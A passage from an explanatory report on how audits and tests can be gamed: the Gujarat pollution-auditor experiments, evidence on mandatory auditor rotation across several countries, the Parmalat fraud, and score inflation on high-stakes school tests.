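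In the second year the researchers also tied each auditor's pay to accuracy, measured by comparing the auditor's readings with the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the control group, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay. These visits provided a second measurement under both systems.

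### False readings and real pollution

Auditors in the control group, which kept the old system, reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. They placed 73% in a narrow band just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's readings falsely showed compliance.

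The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but did not eliminate them. For suspended particles, auditors in the treatment group still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band, when only 14% were there according to the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine of them in the first year and fifteen in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the treatment group. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting better auditors. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, but how honestly they did so depended on who was paying and checking. They kept writing favourable reports for the plants that still hired them, even while they reported more honestly under the new system.

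Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

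The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The rise was small because the reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had far less to fear from an honest auditor than very dirty ones did.

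Plants in both groups knew the dates of the audit visits, so they could fool any auditor by switching on their pollution controls or running the boilers less on those days. Duflo and colleagues thought this more likely under the new system, where a friendly report was harder to get. Some of the remaining gap between audits and re-checks may therefore come from plants that cleaned up for the visit rather than from auditors who lied. But the survey six months later still found lower pollution, so the plants had done more than clean up for the visits.

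### A three-year limit and a lottery

Gujarat's rotation rule already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Reporting was corrupt anyway, so the rotation rule clearly did not make the auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues did not test the rule, so reports might have been even worse without it.

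The likely reason is that the plant chose the replacement. Suppose ten audit firms work in a district, seven of them lenient and three strict. A plant that must change its auditor every three years can hire the lenient firms one after another for 21 years without meeting a strict one. If a lottery assigns an auditor each year, the plant has a 66% chance of getting a strict one at least once in the first three years. A reputation for leniency also brings in no work under a lottery, but when plants can choose, it wins an auditor new clients just as the old ones have to leave. The auditor then has reason to be lenient even in the last year of a contract.

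The laboratory results are harder to apply to real rotation rules because the experiments removed both the old relationship and some or all of the client's choice. Abbink's firms could not choose their next official, and in Dopuch and colleagues' game an auditor who reached the limit moved automatically to a new manager. National rules on auditor rotation generally remove only the relationship, since the company still appoints the next auditor.

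The Gujarat trial cannot show what random assignment would have achieved alone, because the researchers introduced the lottery, the central pool and the re-checks together. They had too few plants to test each separately. They also argued that the parts depended on one another. A plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. An auditor with a generous fee but no supervision could keep the money and invent the readings. Re-checks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients.

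Two findings suggest that checking and pay each had an effect of their own. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been drifting down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed to the jump. Also, when the colleges started re-checking control plants, auditors who had recently had a client re-checked there became more accurate. Corruption also fell sharply in Abbink's game, which had no re-checks or bonuses and is therefore closer to a test of the lottery alone. But his players were anonymous and changed partners every round, while an auditor in Gujarat visited the plant several times and knew who might offer a bribe.

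Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures tentative. They also warned that the gains might shrink after the two-year trial, for example if the colleges doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another trial that the same team ran in Gujarat at the same time. This trial changed the work of the regulator's own inspectors instead of the private auditors. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send them. These plants became only slightly more likely to comply.

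The extra visits were assigned at random and often went to plants where an inspection was less useful. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits it chose. Because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on moderate violators, many of the random visits uncovered offences that were unlikely to be punished heavily. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

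Neither trial changed much at plants just over the limit. The audit reform achieved more because it improved the information about every audited plant in the treatment group, including the very dirty ones that the regulator was willing to punish. The audit trial assigned auditors by lottery, so plants could no longer pick a friendly one. The inspection trial used a lottery to choose which plants got an extra visit, instead of leaving that choice to officials who already had a good idea of where the worst pollution was.

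## Compulsory auditor rotation in practice

Investors rely on accounts that a company prepares itself. An outside auditor checks them each year and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. In most countries the company pays the auditor and has a large say in who is hired, as the factories of Gujarat did before the trial there. To limit this conflict of interest, many governments make companies change auditors after a set number of years. Some of these rules are decades old, and researchers have used them to follow thousands of companies from one auditor to the next.

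### Who picks the auditor, and for how long

In the European Union, a company's shareholders vote on the auditor at the general meeting. The board proposes the candidate on the advice of an audit committee, which oversees the accounts. De Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, note that when managers in practice choose and pay the auditor, the auditor becomes less independent. Losing a new client can also be expensive. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found that American audit firms charged a new client much less in the first year and worked many more hours, then recovered most of that cost over about five years. A firm that upsets the managers and loses the client in its second year may therefore never recover the cost.

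A rotation rule can apply to the audit firm or only to the lead partner, who runs the audit and is responsible for the audit opinion. If only the partner has to change, a colleague takes over, and the firm's methods, its files on the client and most of the team stay the same. If the firm has to change, a new team from a competitor takes over.

Since June 2016, the EU has required listed companies and other "public-interest entities" to change both their audit firm and the lead partner on the audit periodically. An audit firm can serve a company for ten years and must then stay away for at least four. A member state may allow up to 20 years if the company puts the job out to public tender, or 24 if two audit firms work jointly, and the national supervisor can add another two years in exceptional cases. The lead partner can serve for seven years and must then stay away for three. The European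 Commission had originally wanted firms to change after six years, according to *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020). Transitional arrangements let firms that had served a client for more than ten years continue until 2020 or 2023, so many of the compulsory changes are recent.

### What a company's new auditor gains and loses

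Supporters of rotation worry most about familiarity. An auditor who has worked with the same managers for many years may trust them and repeat last year's checks out of habit. Managers can then predict where the auditor will look and hide a misstatement somewhere else. A new auditor with a different plan should make this evaluator-specific gaming harder. A fixed term also gives the auditor less to lose by objecting, since the fees will end anyway.

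The prospect of being replaced may change how auditors behave before they leave. A partner who let a doubtful figure pass last year may correct it now to avoid the embarrassment of a successor finding it. This works only if the partner expects the successor to look closely and report what they find.

The main argument against rotation is that a new auditor knows less about the company. Large companies have their own systems and unusual transactions, and some of what an auditor learns about them never gets into the files. An auditor with a short term also has less reason to learn, because it has fewer years to use the knowledge. Companies have to run a selection process and then explain their business again. Audit firms may offer a low fee to win the job and then do less work to keep it profitable. EU law requires the old firm to prepare a hand-over file for the new one, which should preserve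 some of the knowledge but may also pass on some of the old firm's assumptions.

### Judging an audit from outside

Nobody outside a company can count the misstatements that its auditor missed. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for audit quality. The most common one starts from the difference between profit and cash. If a company delivers a machine in December and the customer pays in March, the sale adds to this year's profit but not to this year's cash. Accountants call such differences accruals. Most are legitimate, but managers can raise profit by assuming, for example, that nearly every customer will pay. Researchers estimate what accruals would be normal for the company, usually from its growth in sales and its stock of equipment, and call the rest discretionary:

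total accruals = profit − cash from operations

discretionary accruals = total accruals − accruals predicted by the model

Suppose a company with assets of €100 million reports a profit of €9 million, and its operations bring in a net €4 million of cash. Its accruals are the difference, €5 million, or 5% of its assets. If the model predicts 3%, the remaining 2% is discretionary. Researchers read large discretionary accruals as a sign that managers inflated profit and the auditor let them.

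The model may be wrong about the company. A new line of business with slow-paying customers would raise accruals without any manipulation, and a fraud that invents cash along with profit would leave the difference between profit and cash unchanged. Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports a related complaint from South Korean companies that lower discretionary accruals might only show that auditors had stopped allowing acceptable alternative treatments. An auditor who always insists on the most common method would do well on this measure, whether or not the accounts became more accurate.

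Audit adjustments are changes that the auditor makes the company accept before it publishes its accounts. They are better evidence that the auditor found something, but their number also depends on how many errors there were to find, so it can fall even when auditors catch a larger share of them. If 40 of 100 companies have an error in their draft accounts, auditors who catch half of the errors make 20 adjustments. If the companies become more careful and only 16 drafts contain an error, auditors who catch three-quarters of them make 12 adjustments.

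Some researchers count restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. A restatement shows that an earlier audit missed something, but often also that someone has since found it. Others look at warnings in the auditor's report or at faults a regulator finds when inspecting the audit. All these measures depend on someone noticing the problem, so they miss well-hidden misstatements.

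### A new partner from the same firm

China is one of the few places where researchers can observe audit adjustments. Since 2006, audit firms there have had to tell the Ministry of Finance each listed company's pre-audit profit, so officials can compare it with the published figure. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used these data to examine China's five-year limit on audit partners. Their sample had 6,341 annual company observations from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business School's summary of the paper.

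Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The rise in the last year fits the idea that partners fix problems before a colleague sees their work, as auditors in an earlier experiment said they would. The successor's fresh view cannot explain that rise, because the successor had not yet taken over.

The rise in adjustments in the successor's first year is harder to interpret. The new partner may have found errors that the old one had missed or tolerated. But the client may also have learned which accounting choices the old partner would accept and prepared its accounts accordingly. It would then need more corrections until it learned the new partner's preferences. In that case, the adjustments would show that the client's knowledge of the old partner had lost its value, but not that the published accounts had become more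 accurate.

Gipper and colleagues found much less in the United States. They used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, covering 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The sample included 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them required by the five-year limit. Almost all their indirect measures of audit quality, including accruals, fraud scores and inspection findings, were no different early or late in a partner's term. The exception was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a new partner arrived, which might be a small benefit of a fresh look.

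This result is probably not due to a lack of data. Gipper and colleagues could have detected a change in discretionary accruals as small as 0.09% of a company's assets for each year of the partner's term, or $900,000 for a company with assets of $1 billion. They suggest that strict oversight and the threat of lawsuits keep American partners careful, or that five years is too short for standards to slip. Every partner in the sample faced the same five-year limit, so the data cannot show what would happen if a partner stayed for fifteen years.

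The Chinese and American results may be compatible, because most of the American measures come from published accounts or from later checks. A partner could demand many small corrections that matter to the client but barely change a company's accruals. The Chinese data also show a higher rate of adjustment only in the years just before and after a change of partner. If partners are stricter in their first and last years, a five-year average will understate the difference.

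American audit firms also often choose the next partner for large and complex clients well in advance, and that partner "shadows" the departing one, gaining some familiarity with the client before taking over. Gipper and colleagues found evidence of this in time sheets. At these clients, partners as a group worked more hours in the last year of the old partner's term, and the new partner's hours did not jump afterwards as they did at smaller clients. The published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, describes these arrangements as costly efforts to prevent disruption and failed audits.

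Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but it may also pass on the old partner's view of which managers to trust and which items need little checking. It gives a client that has learned to satisfy the old partner a year to get to know the new one while the old one is still there.

By contrast, clients whose audit partner left before the five years were up were more likely to restate their accounts in the year before the change, especially if the partner had no ordinary reason to leave, such as retirement or promotion. Audit firms seem to replace some partners because an audit has gone badly. Counting these departures together with compulsory ones in a study could therefore make problems that led to the change look like effects of rotation.

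### A new firm

Italy has made listed companies change audit firms every nine years since 1975, and in 2006 it added a six-year limit for the partner in charge. Horton and colleagues used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two rules. In years when a new partner took over, measures such as abnormal accruals were between 26% and 36% lower. A new firm brought no further improvement. Investors also seemed to find reported profits more informative after a change of partner and less informative after a change of firm, judging by how closely share returns followed profits.

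Italy had no companies under the partner rule alone, so the data cannot show whether that rule would be enough without the firm rule. Horton and colleagues warn that partners may behave well only because another firm will eventually see their work. A colleague who takes over from a partner has more reason than a competitor to keep quiet about an old mistake, since exposing it would embarrass their own firm. But Horton and colleagues also looked at the years before 2006, when only the firm had to change, and found little sign that the firm rule had improved accounts on its own.

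Italy raised the partner limit to seven years in 2013. If a new client's first partner stays for all seven, the successor has only two years before the client must change firms. Mazza and colleagues (2026) found that partners who could expect only a short time with a client delivered lower-quality audits. EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, which summarises the study, gives lower investment in learning about the client as one likely reason. In the first year, a partner with two years left may notice things the previous partner missed, but then see little point in learning more for the second year. That would reconcile Mazza's result with the improvement that Horton and colleagues saw when a new partner arrived.

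Evidence from audit reports suggests the opposite of Horton's findings about the value of changing firms. Large European companies' audit reports now describe "key audit matters", the issues that needed the most attention from the auditor, such as the value of a recent acquisition. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, compared these lists from one year to the next in 6,103 reports from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. A new audit firm changed the topics considerably, while a new partner from the same firm changed them only slightly. The effect appeared only in the year of the change. Federsel suggests that firms standardise their work, so a new partner tends to look at the same things as the previous one.

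Key audit matters show where an auditor says the main risks were, so they are a fairly direct test of whether a new firm looks at the company differently. They are weaker evidence that the audit is better. The new firm may have found a risk that the old one overlooked, dropped one that still deserved attention, or brought the list of topics it normally uses for companies in that industry. Federsel's results and Horton's do not contradict each other, because a new firm can take a fresh look at a client without the client's published accounts becoming more accurate.

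In the Netherlands, many listed companies changed auditors early because they expected a national rule to take effect in 2014. De Jong and colleagues examined the annual reports of Dutch listed companies for 2012 to 2016 and found that errors were more likely in a new firm's first audit. They also found that audit firms offered discounts to large, prestigious clients, and thought this "trophy client effect" might make the problem worse. Most groups in their survey, including auditors, still supported compulsory rotation.

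The evidence is similarly mixed for American companies that changed audit firms voluntarily. Gipper and colleagues found that in the first year, the new firm was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's internal controls. The regulator was also more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit, so a new auditor can be both stricter and less competent. But these changes were rare, and companies in trouble may be more likely to make them, so some of the weaknesses may have caused the change.

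### When the regulator chooses

South Korea has gone further than the EU. A listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, and the regulator then assigns one for the next three. This stops the company from picking another lenient firm when the assigned term begins, an option that made Gujarat's old three-year limit easy to evade. But the company still pays the assigned auditor, and South Korea has no equivalent of the Gujarat trial's routine re-measurement of audit results. The company also knows years in advance when the regulator will choose its auditor.

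Researchers disagree about whether assignment has improved audits. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that companies with assigned auditors did less "earnings smoothing", moving profit between good and bad years to make results look steady. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) also reports that quality improved, particularly where auditors put in more effort, but declined when the assignment ended. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025), published in the same journal issue, instead reports that audit quality fell on average, and rose only at companies whose previous auditor had been there for six years or more.

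The studies disagree on whether assigning auditors helps, but both suggest that the old auditor's departure may matter more than who picks the new one. In the study that found an improvement, companies with assigned auditors did no better overall than companies that had freely chosen an auditor and kept it for the same length of time. In the study that found a decline, the exceptions were companies that had just ended a long relationship with an auditor.

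Companies make the same argument for their own reasons. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* describes a study in which average discretionary accruals fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019 among companies due for assignment. If accruals were scaled by assets, as is usual, the fall was equal to 1.6% of a company's assets. Adjustments at these companies also tended to increase in the year before assignment. The companies said that the prospect of replacement had caused the change, so the regulator did not need to choose the successor. But auditors may have worried more about a successor because the client could not choose it. The wider accounting reform at the time may also have contributed.

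An improvement just before a new auditor takes over could help explain why the studies disagree. If auditors clean up the accounts in 2019 because they will lose the client in 2020, a comparison of those two years may show no gain from the new auditor. A comparison that starts in 2017 would give a better result because it includes the years before the clean-up.

### How different is the successor?

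A change of auditor matters less if the new one shares the old one's habits or loyalties. Donghui Wu, Jeffrey Pittman and Lin Wang studied 4,257 pairs of departing and incoming partners in China between 2003 and 2015, along with 53,046 pairs that audit firms could have formed but did not. Audit firms preferred successors who had worked in a team with the departing partner, according to CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?*. The preference was stronger for clients with complicated accounts.

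Wu and his colleagues found no evidence that these ties reduced audit quality, even though a friend might hesitate to expose a friend's mistakes. Successors who had worked with their predecessors were more likely to issue a modified opinion, which warns readers of a problem in the accounts. Wu thinks that trust helps the departing partner pass on what is hard to write down, which might include suspicions about the client. But the firms chose the pairs, and may have picked former teammates for clients where they already expected trouble, so some of the extra warnings could reflect the clients rather than the friendship.

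Changing the firm removes most of these personal ties, but large companies have few firms to choose from. De Jong and colleagues report that in 2011 four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) held more than 85% of the audit market for public-interest entities in the vast majority of EU countries. A company that must leave one of them has three others left, or two if one of those already advises it on something that would compromise an audit. The EU rule also allows a company to alternate between the same two firms indefinitely, because each has to stay away for only four years while the other can serve for ten.

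These firms follow the same international auditing standards and recruit from the same universities, but Federsel's results show that they disagree about which parts of a company's accounts deserve most attention. They may agree much more about what counts as good presentation than about where the risks are. If so, a clear file and a plausible explanation would help a company with any of these firms, but knowing one firm's usual checks would help only until that firm left.

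De Jong and colleagues cite experience in Italy and South Korea that suggests rotation may reduce competition for audits instead of increasing it. A study of the older Italian rule found that it had done little to help medium-sized firms compete with large ones. The vacancies that rotation creates mainly attract firms that already have the staff and international offices to fill them.

### How Parmalat kept its old auditor

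The case of the Italian food company Parmalat shows that a client can obey a rotation rule and still keep its old auditor where a change matters most. Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited Parmalat during the 1990s and reached the nine-year limit in 1999. Deloitte then took over as the group's main auditor, but Grant Thornton continued to audit several subsidiaries, including Bonlat, a finance company in the Cayman Islands.

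Parmalat's managers used Bonlat to hold fictitious assets. Its accounts included €3.95 billion supposedly deposited with Bank of America, but in December 2003 the bank said the account did not exist and that the document confirming it was forged. Parmalat collapsed within days. Deloitte had signed off on the group's accounts for several years while relying on Grant Thornton's work for Bonlat.

After rotation, the new auditor was responsible for the group as a whole but did not itself audit the subsidiary that held the invented money. The case shows that a rotation rule has to cover every part of a group, or managers can move the false figures to wherever the old auditor still works, though one fraud cannot show how often companies exploit such gaps. According to Horton and colleagues, Parmalat and other scandals led Italy to add the limit on partners. That limit alone would not have closed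 the gap, because a new Grant Thornton partner could still have relied on the firm's old work at Bonlat.

### The rules in 2026

The EU still requires both kinds of rotation. The European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025) presented compulsory rotation as part of a reform to improve audits and restore investors' confidence. The Commission held a new consultation in April 2026, but it was about differences in how national regulators supervise auditors, according to Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?* (2026). Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has kept a ten-year limit, which a company can extend to 20 years by holding a tender.

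The United States limits audit partners to five years but sets no limit for firms. Its audit regulator considered limiting firms too after the financial crisis. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid such a rule, and the regulator dropped the idea in early 2014. The Senate did not pass the House bill, although the Australian Treasury's *Treasury Audit Options Paper July 2026* (2026) describes the ban as law.

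Australia also limits how long a partner, but not a firm, can audit a company, generally to five years out of seven. In 2022, audit firms had been with the country's 200 largest listed companies for an average of 13.2 years, and one had been there for 58. The four largest firms audited about 96% of these companies. *Unpacking proposed reforms of accounting and auditing firms*, by the AICD, which represents company directors, explains that the Treasury's options include a compulsory tender every ten years and a change of firm every 20. The AICD supported regular tenders but opposed compulsory changes of firm, partly because it thought they could undermine a competitive tender. The Australian Shareholders' Association's *Submission to Treasury Regulation of accounting auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026) favoured both tenders and an expectation that companies would change firms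 within 20 years. The Treasury's consultation closed on 12 August.

South Korea may change its system more fundamentally, as the regulator plans to re-examine periodic assignment from scratch in 2027, according to Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026). Audit fees have risen sharply since the system began, while some researchers have found no improvement in quality. An earlier study for the regulator recommended letting companies choose their own auditors for nine years instead of six, Asia Business Daily reported. For the 2026 financial year, the regulator notified 1,230 companies in advance that they would be assigned an auditor, 506 of them under the periodic system and the rest for company-specific reasons, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies*.

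In 2025 the regulator let three companies with good governance postpone their auditor assignment for three years, Asia Business Daily reported. The newspaper also reported that draft rules from July 2026 would let the regulator assign medium-sized audit firms with top quality ratings to larger companies than before. Officials also worry about what happens when companies can choose their own auditors again. Park (2026), in *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토*, reports that they will review the accounts of companies whose audit hours have fallen sharply. Audit firms are competing hard for clients, and clients are asking for lower fees because auditors now use AI.

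### More honest clients, or more practised ones

A company and its auditor produce the final accounts together, so better accounts do not show which of them changed. If discretionary accruals fall after a rotation, managers may have stopped manipulating the figures. They may also have tried as hard as before but had a stricter auditor, or switched to manipulating items that the researchers' model does not count. The Chinese data come closest to separating the company's conduct from the auditor's because they include profit before the audit. But they show only the errors that the auditor corrected, so an error hidden well enough to escape the auditor would look like an honest figure.

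None of these studies measured how skilled companies became at handling auditors. A finance director who has worked with four audit firms will have learned which documents new auditors ask for first, and how to explain an awkward transaction to them. These skills can help an honest company get an accurate audit at a reasonable price, but they could also help a dishonest one get a false figure past a team that doesn't yet know the business. The first-year errors in the Netherlands suggest that new teams do miss things.

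Some of the effects were short-lived. Adjustments in China rose around the change of partner, and the new topics in European audit reports appeared mainly in a new firm's first year. The new auditor may have found the old problems and the company fixed them, the auditor may have settled into a routine, or the client may have learned what the new auditor wanted. A company that had become more skilled at dealing with auditors in general might learn this faster at each change.

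Italy would be a good place to look for such a skill, because some of its companies have changed audit firms several times since 1975. Researchers could compare the adjustments after a company's first change with those after its fourth, and have an independent team re-audit a random sample of the published accounts. If both the adjustments and the errors found by the re-audits fell, the companies would probably have become more honest or more careful. If only the adjustments fell, the companies would have become better at getting errors past a new auditor.

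## Do rising exam scores carry over to a second test?

Education researchers can often check independently for score inflation, the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect better knowledge of the subject. Studies of auditor rotation lack such an independent check. When a school system attaches consequences to one test, researchers compare the gains on that test with those on another test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for.

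In the United States the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils in each state, mainly in the fourth and eighth grades. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover much more of a subject than an ordinary exam. Teachers have little reason to drill pupils for it because it gives no results for individual pupils or schools. Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of the spread of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

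### The test a district had dropped

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), an early and influential study, looked at third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. Until 1986 the district used one commercial multiple-choice test, which its schools prepared for. It then switched to another with much the same format and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

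The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, which count school years and tenths of a year (or "months"). The national midpoint for third-graders in spring was 3.7.

| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

When the test changed, the schools' mathematics scores fell by about half a year, partly because the new test had more recent and tougher national norms. Scores then recovered, mostly within a year. But pupils in 1990 scored about four months lower on the old test than pupils in 1986 had, so scores on each test were highest while that test counted. When the same pupils sat both tests in 1990, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one, after an adjustment for the difference in norms. Five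 of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower.

In reading, scores on the old test also fell by four months, but scores on the new test barely rose after 1987, and by 1990 the median school did no better on the new test than on the old. Schools had apparently lost their advantage on the old test without gaining one on the new test. A change in the pupils probably doesn't explain this, because the average share of minority pupils hardly changed.

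Richard Phelps, a persistent critic of this research, thinks its proponents have misidentified the cause of inflated scores. In *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies* (2017), he blames lax security, which lets teachers see the questions beforehand or cheat on the day. He also doubts that a test without stakes can serve as a check, since pupils may not bother to try.

Koretz and colleagues had anticipated much of this. A few weeks after the district's exam, they gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with similar content but different questions. If the pupils had learned leaked answers, or stopped trying when nothing was at stake, their scores should have dropped. The medians stayed within one month and two percentile points of the originals. The researchers acknowledged that recent practice may have helped the pupils and hidden a small drop. However, it would have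 taken a coincidence for practice to cancel the other two effects in all three subjects.

Another group of about 700 pupils took a mathematics test that the researchers wrote to cover the same content as the district's exam in a different format, including open-ended questions. The researchers tried the test out in two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. After this adjustment, the 700 pupils scored 15 percentile points lower than on their own district's exam. The pupils' learning therefore carried over to new questions of the familiar type, but much less well to unfamiliar ones.

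Phelps has a stronger objection when he says that nobody can replicate a study of a secret district with secret tests. Koretz and colleagues had a practical reason for the secrecy, since another district had pulled out weeks before the testing for fear of the political consequences, but the problem remains. Phelps also objects that they called the exam "high-stakes" because people perceived it that way, though it may have carried no formal penalties. Later studies of states are easier to check because the tests are named and the results are public.

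### Lax security or high stakes?

Phelps's own case draws on a 1980s scandal. John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, noticed that every state using nationally normed tests reported that its pupils were above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Most of these tests carried no formal stakes, and districts could give and mark them themselves and reuse the same questions for years.

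*The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) reanalyzed Cannell's figures and estimated inflation by comparing each state's margin over the national average on these tests with its margin on NAEP. The excess was 11.4 percentile points in 13 states that had some high-stakes testing and 8.2 points in 12 states that had none, but the difference was not statistically significant. The excess was 10.6 points in states with lax security and 8.9 in those with tight security. Phelps concluded that lax security caused the inflation, but the gap for security (1.7 points) is smaller than the gap for stakes (3.2 points).

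The state data also pose a problem for Phelps's view. Eight of the ten states with tight security had high-stakes tests, while 15 of the 19 with lax security had none. If security were all that mattered, the high-stakes states should have had less inflation than the others, but they had slightly more. With so few states and so rough a measure, the data are only weak evidence for either side. Phelps also attributes the inflation to officials who wanted credit for rising scores, and such credit is a reward for good results even if no law provides for it.

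He cites university admission tests and licensing exams as high-stakes tests that show no inflation because their security is tight. A flat average does not rule out inflation, which could be hiding a fall in knowledge. Still, weak security and teaching to the test could both inflate scores, and comparing two scores usually cannot separate their effects.

### Kentucky and Texas in the 1990s

Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s as part of a school reform. The state's elementary reading score almost doubled, from 32.4 in 1992–93 to 63.8 in 1996–97, as White reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (1997). The test covered much the same skills as NAEP, but between 1992 and 1994 fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test and slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz made this comparison at a forum covered by Cech in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions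 of Progress’ Under NCLB* (2008). When Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), the teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's NAEP reading score later rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Over the same period, the share of pupils excluded from the test because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9%, which could have raised the average by itself. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that Lauress Wise used the excluded pupils' state test results to estimate how they would have done on NAEP, and that the gain remained. Kentucky's children therefore probably did come to read better, but the first jump in state scores was a poor guide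 to when or how much they improved.

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and the results were also used to evaluate teachers and head teachers. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, while the gains on TAAS ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. Texas clearly outpaced the country on NAEP only in fourth-grade mathematics, where its scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, but the TAAS gains were larger.

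The gap between black and white pupils also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On TAAS, it was about half as large and shrinking fast. TAAS was easy enough for some pupils to reach the top of the scale, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. But a low ceiling would also hold down the TAAS gains, which makes the difference in overall gains between the two tests harder to explain.

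Klein and colleagues suspected narrow preparation, because each year's TAAS looked much like the last one and the state released the old questions, but they could not show that this was the cause. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils, so Phelps's explanation remains possible in Texas. His point about effort is weaker here, because low effort on NAEP would affect the trend only if pupils were trying less in 1998 than in 1994.

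In a smaller study, the same researchers gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests a few weeks after TAAS. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But a school's average on TAAS mathematics had a correlation of 0.02 with its average on the open-ended mathematics test. Among individual pupils the correlation was a more normal 0.46. Schools may have differed so much in how they prepared for TAAS that their average scores on it no longer showed which schools' pupils knew more mathematics. The 20 schools came from one part of the state and were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from them.

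### Why honest tests can disagree

Two mathematics tests may cover different topics or weight them differently. Suppose a school spends more time on fractions and less on geometry, and its pupils gain 10 points on fractions and lose 5 on geometry. On a state test that gives fractions 80% of the marks and geometry the rest, the average rises by 7 points. On a second test that divides the marks equally, it rises by 2.5. Nobody has cheated, and the pupils are better at fractions. Whether the 4.5-point difference counts as inflation depends on what the state claims to be measuring. The larger figure is a fair report if the state has decided that fractions matter most, but not if it tells parents that their children are better at mathematics.

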